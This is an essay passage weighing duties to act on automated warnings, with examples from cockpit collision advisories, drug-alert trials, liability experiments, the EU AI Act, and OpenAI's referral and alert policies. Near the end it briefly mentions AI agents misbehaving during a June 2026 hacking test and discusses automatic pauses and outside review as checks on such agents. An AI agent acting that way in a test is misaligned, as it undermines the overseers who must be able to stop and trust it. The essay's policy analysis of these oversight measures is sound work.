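In October 2002 the investigators recommended that pilots should have to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. That is now the rule in Europe, so pilots no longer have to choose between the two, as the Tupolev's captain did. The UK CAA's text of the rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately, even if the advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is when obeying would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, and in the meantime they are not responsible for its separation from other affected aircraft.

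Compliance is still far from complete. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar records from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed 37.9% of them on a strict test, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed required.

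The strict test is too harsh because a crew that responds correctly can fail it by a fraction of a second. International guidance expects pilots to react within five seconds, and an aircraft in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds of standard acceleration to reach the required rate of descent. When Michalski and Drozdowski allowed for reaction time and acceleration, the share of cases that passed rose to 55.0%. In another 31.4% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the right direction, but too slowly.

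About six in seven crews responded in the right direction, far better than the response to most drug alerts. The results were worse for the advisories that demand the most of crews, the instructions to climb or descend. Pilots correctly followed no more than a third of these on either test, and in about 5% of cases they went the opposite way. The radar data are also limited because the tracking system updates only every four seconds. The figures don't show how much effect the rule had, since there is no comparable measurement from before it.

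Pilots may have fallen short because they trusted their own eyes, though Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they can see. TCAS also has to be working and set to give instructions. In a two-week sample of 122,068 flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS for more than five minutes, and 0.6% had it in a mode that gives no instructions.

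Although the law requires pilots to obey these warnings, aircraft makers have kept working to make them less frequent and easier to follow. According to 50SkyShades, an aviation news site, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

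### Why a fixed response works in the cockpit

Several features of the collision hazard make a fixed response sensible. At Überlingen the crews had about 35 seconds between the instruction and the impact, too little time to investigate. The device detects only one kind of danger and has only a few remedies. Engineers have tested it, and Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots followed its instructions.

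The response is also cheap, and the pilot returns to the previous course afterwards. Suppose that a needless climb costs $1,000 in fuel and disruption, and that a collision costs $710 million, counting $10 million for each of 71 lives. Under the cost-loss rule, climbing is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 700,000 chance of preventing a collision. Obeying thousands of false alarms would cost less than one collision, as long as the manoeuvres did not create a new danger.

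The rule has value beyond the advisory's accuracy because it coordinates the crews. If each crew decided for itself whether the advisory was credible, neither could count on the other to follow it. Few of the hazards that AI systems warn about require this kind of coordination. One doctor's response to a sepsis alert, for example, doesn't usually depend on what another doctor does at the same moment.

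### A drug order that the computer blocked

In a randomised trial at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that came close to compelling a response. It made it nearly impossible for doctors to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect until the patient bleeds. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to this alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination.

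The clinicians' orders set off 342 alerts. Strom and colleagues counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57.2% in the blocking group and 13.5% in the other group, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Most other changes to alerts have had smaller effects.

The university's review board, which protects people in research, stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocking group did not get one of the drugs when they needed it. None were harmed, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

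It is hard to say whether the block did more good than harm, because the trial measured orders and not bleeding. The results imply that there were 194 alerts with the block and 148 without it, so the block changed about 85 orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients. If one in 100 of those drug combinations would have caused a serious bleed, the block prevented about one bleed. If one in ten would have, it prevented eight or nine. The trial also tracked orders for only ten minutes, and in the Seoul emergency department, many doctors who dropped an order after an alert entered it again within 48 hours.

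A needless block, unlike a needless climb, can leave a sick patient without treatment, and the doctor may know why this patient needs both drugs.

### Having to give a reason

A milder approach is to let people override a warning only after responding to it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, using alerts about combining warfarin with a group of common painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the other saw an ordinary commercial alert they could ignore. Both groups followed the recommendation only about a quarter of the time, with no detectable difference between them. The required reply in the *AI Watchdog* experiment had no detectable benefit either.

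Asking people for a reason can change their decisions when a colleague may read it. Daniella Meeker and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 47 American primary care practices in *JAMA* in 2016. In some of the practices, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics do not treat were asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record showed that they had given none. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any such measure, so the justification accounts for a drop of about seven percentage points.

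The two trials differ in too many ways to prove that the audience caused the different results. Clicking past a box also takes much less work than writing a sentence to defend a choice. But the contrast suggests that a hospital or company should not expect much from a compulsory click or a menu of reasons that nobody reads. In the Saudi records described earlier, more than a third of overrides had no recorded reason.

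### Being sued for ignoring a flag

Liability compels a response less directly than a rule does. Anyone who ignores a warning and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the decision to a jury, even if no rule required them to obey it. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist whose patient had sued over a missed brain bleed or cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too.

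Reading a short description differs from sitting through a trial, where the radiologist's lawyers could explain how often the software raises false flags. But radiologists can become more careful, or more afraid, without being certain how juries would decide. The result gives them a reason to act on flags they think are false, and to relax when the software finds nothing, since the lack of a flag would help their defence. Relaxing in this way encourages the errors of omission that automation researchers worry about.

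Legal pressure can lead to needless care. Suppose that a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a scan that the software has flagged, and that one in 200 of these disputed flags is a real tumour. A follow-up scan costs $400, and catching a tumour early is worth $40,000 to the patient, so a follow-up is justified only if the chance of a tumour is at least 1%. Here it is 0.5%. But if each missed tumour costs the radiologist $10,000 on average in legal trouble, and ordering a scan takes $10 of their time, it is in their interest to order one whenever the chance is above 0.1%. They will order a follow-up for every disputed flag, and 199 in 200 will find nothing.

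Liability helps when the decision-maker would otherwise bear too little of the harm. OpenAI's own threshold for calling the police was probably too high before the Tumbler Ridge attack, and the prospect of 41 lawsuits lowers it. The same pressure can correct a company's indifference or push a doctor into ordering needless tests, depending on who bears the burden of a false alarm.

Hospital records would differ depending on whether radiologists were taking more care or protecting themselves from liability. Radiologists taking more care would look again at the flagged area and order follow-ups for more of the real tumours, with few extra scans for healthy patients. Radiologists protecting themselves would order more scans for both groups. The jury experiment cannot show which is more common because it tested jurors, not radiologists.

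Liability may also discourage companies from looking for hazards. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's software flagged the account. A company that never scanned its users' conversations would not have created that evidence. Unless the law also penalises a failure to look, companies may be legally safest if they generate fewer warnings.

### What current rules and promises require

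European law on AI mostly does the opposite of the cockpit rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Gaube and colleagues note, requires people to oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

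The article protects people's power to override an AI system but does not require them to act on a correct warning. A rule requiring nurses to follow a sepsis score would be hard to reconcile with the article.

Article 14 does not yet apply in practice. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

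OpenAI has changed its own practice in Canada since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, the company says that under its enhanced protocol for police referrals, it would now report the first account it banned. This lowers the threshold for referral, because the same evidence would now lead to a different decision. But the company can revise this promise, and whether the change does more good than harm depends on how many similar accounts it would now refer.

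After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also promised to escalate warnings about its own AI agents faster. Staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves the alert. In the June 2026 hacking test, by contrast, work continued unless someone decided to stop it.

The effect of the automatic pause depends largely on what counts as resolving an alert. The responders in June investigated before advising that the test could continue, and if their investigation had counted as a resolution, the pause would not have stopped the test. Staff who want to finish a test also have a reason to close alerts quickly. A stronger version of the pause would require someone outside the team running the test to agree before it resumed.

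### Whether duties to act do more harm than good

The main objection to such duties is that they increase false alarms, because people who face punishment for a missed hazard will set their detectors to go off more readily. For every 100 hazards, the sensitive setting from the discussion of the cry-wolf effect catches 90 and produces 270 false alarms, while the strict setting catches 60 and produces 20. If everyone has to act on every alarm, choosing the sensitive setting prevents 30 more hazards but causes 250 more needless responses, or about eight for each additional hazard prevented.

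Preventing a mid-air collision would easily justify eight needless climbs, and preventing a mass shooting would justify eight needless police visits, but the real ratio for rare violence is probably in the hundreds or thousands. A strict alarm setting protects people better when they respond only as often as they expect alarms to be true, but a sensitive setting protects them better when they must always respond. A duty to act can therefore make a more sensitive detector usable, provided that needless responses impose little burden.

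Another objection is that rules take away judgement where people need it. Judgement is worth keeping when the recipient has relevant information that the system lacks.

| Warning | Time to decide | Cost of a needless response | What the recipient may know that the system doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advisory | Seconds | A brief change of height | Very little |
| Dangerous drug combination | Minutes to hours | A delay in treatment | Why this patient needs both drugs |
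| AI agents misbehaving in a test | Minutes to hours | A paused test | What the test was meant to produce |
| User describing violence to a chatbot | Hours to days | Police at an innocent person's door | Whether the user is writing fiction |

The Tupolev's crew had less information than their warning device, which had coordinated with the Boeing. A rule requiring them to follow the device would have saved them. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, had good reason to doubt his system's alarm, and a rule requiring his superiors to launch on a confirmed alarm could have been catastrophic. In the drug trial, some doctors had good reasons to prescribe the combination, but the block could not take those reasons into account.

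Between those extremes, a rule can require a check and leave the final decision to people. The sponsor of a chemical plant might have to commission an outside review of any warning above an agreed threshold, without having to close the plant. An AI company might have to pause a test until a second team had looked at the logs. Such a duty does little harm when the warning is false, so it can apply to many more warnings than a duty to shut down. It also leaves a record of who decided to carry on.

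A rule that compels a response still needs somebody to do the checking. Software maintainers usually have 90 days from a report before the finder publishes the flaw, but by Anthropic's own count, more than half of the flaws it had reported by May 2026 were still open after that period.
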